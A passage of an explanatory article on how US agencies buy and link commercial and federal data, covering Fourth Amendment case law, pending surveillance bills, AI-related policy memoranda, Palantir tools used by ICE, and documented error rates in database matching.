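Emil Michael responded to Anthropic that the contract needed no extra limit because law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Whether he is right depends on whether buying records counts as surveillance.

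The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. For decades the courts held that it did not cover records people had given to a third party, such as a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, ruling that the government needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of past location data from phone masts, because that data could reveal so much about a person. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this reasoning to much shorter periods, since even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

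*Chatrie* began with a bank robbery in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they had Google identify phones that were near the bank around the time of the crime. A Locate X user can do much the same by drawing a shape on a map. Legally, the difference is that Google was ordered to provide the data, while the broker sells it voluntarily. Agencies maintain that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to produce records. According to Laperruque, they have never published their full legal reasoning, and no independent court has ruled on it.

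One argument for allowing these purchases is that a police officer does not need a warrant to buy a newspaper, and it would be odd if a marketing firm could buy data that an agency looking for spies could not. On the other hand, a marketing firm can't arrest anyone, and the people in the data did not knowingly offer it for sale to the government. The Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* also rested on how much the records reveal, which doesn't change when someone pays for them.

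The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. A broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January.

The Democratic majority that takes over then could revive either bill, or attach a limit on data purchases to the Section 702 renewal that the administration wants. It may not try, since more Republicans than Democrats voted for the 2024 bill in the House and the Biden administration opposed it. President Trump could also veto a new bill.

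Until then, agencies mostly set their own limits. A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data but does not say that location data is sensitive. Each agency decides whether a data set contains a "substantial" amount of information about Americans, and which safeguards to apply. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI added rules that year, but on 5 June 2026 Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The new memorandum requires the use of AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but Just Security finds no details in it about how agencies should ensure this. A fuller framework was due in September, but there has been no public sign of it.

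European law generally protects personal data regardless of how a government gets it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a broker needs a legal basis to sell someone's location, and a separate directive allows the police to process personal data only as far as their tasks require. National security, however, remains the responsibility of each member state. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders phone companies to hand over data for national security, but a voluntary sale involves no such order. Britain, outside the EU, regulates its intelligence agencies' use of "bulk personal datasets" however they acquired them. The agencies normally need a warrant approved by a senior judge. In 2024 Parliament relaxed this for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, so the safeguards for a purchased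 dataset depend heavily on how the agencies and judges classify it.

### Joined databases and immigration enforcement

The government also holds a lot of data it did not have to buy. American agencies traditionally kept tax, health and benefit records apart, partly because a 1974 privacy law restricts sharing. In March 2025 Trump ordered them to share unclassified records with one another to find waste and fraud. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has since sought addresses from the IRS and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which has data on about 79 million people.

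In September 2026 Trump ordered the creation of America.gov, a single AI-based website for federal services. According to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the order says that agencies will keep custody of their own records and that the site is not meant to become a central system of records on individuals. But records can be aggregated without being stored centrally, because a program with permission to query ten databases can combine their records on one person as well as a program that searches a single large database.

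ICE has used software from Palantir for years. One tool, FALCON-SA, links government and commercial records, and investigators have used it to find previously unknown connections between people and organisations. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir another $30 million for a new platform. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets for deportation on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. ICE can also draw on utility records, driving licences and number plates. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2022 that ICE could learn the new address of three in four American adults when they connected their gas, electricity, phone or internet.

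The border agency uses a similar method to analyse drivers' movements. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that Border Patrol was recording number plates with cameras across the country and using an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Local police then stopped some of them on a pretext such as speeding. The report described cases in which officers questioned and searched drivers but found nothing illegal.

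### What is known about results

Public evidence does not show how many plots, spies or smugglers AI analysis of bought data has helped the Pentagon or any other American agency to find, how many people it has wrongly flagged, or whether agencies use it on Americans in bulk. The Pentagon's figures for its AI platform measure how much staff use it, not what it achieves. In five months, 1.3 million staff wrote "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means 50 million, the average user wrote fewer than two a week. The department also says that AI has cut many tasks from months to days, but it does not say which tasks or whether the quicker answers were right.

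The measured results of linking federal databases are mixed. In 2025 ICE asked the IRS to confirm the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS could match only about 47,000, fewer than 4%, largely because ICE's details were incomplete. A judge blocked the arrangement that November, and early in 2026 the IRS admitted in court that it had improperly shared confidential information on thousands of people. A language model might have resolved more of the misspelt names and partial addresses, but it could not have supplied addresses that neither agency had.

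A check of voter rolls gives a better idea of the errors. The federal government connected SAVE, its service for verifying immigration status, to Social Security records so that states could check their entire voter rolls. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 might not be citizens. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the people flagged there had already proved their citizenship when they registered. The county could discover this only because another office held documents independent of the federal databases, and people flagged in a secret intelligence search would have no such office to turn to.

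ICE's arrests rose sharply after the start of 2025, but the increase doesn't show how much Palantir's tools helped, because the agency also received far more money and, by its own count, grew from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 within a year. ProPublica found more than 170 cases in 2025 of immigration agents holding American citizens. Agents stop people for many reasons, including how they look and where they work, so these cases don't show how often a wrong record was to blame.
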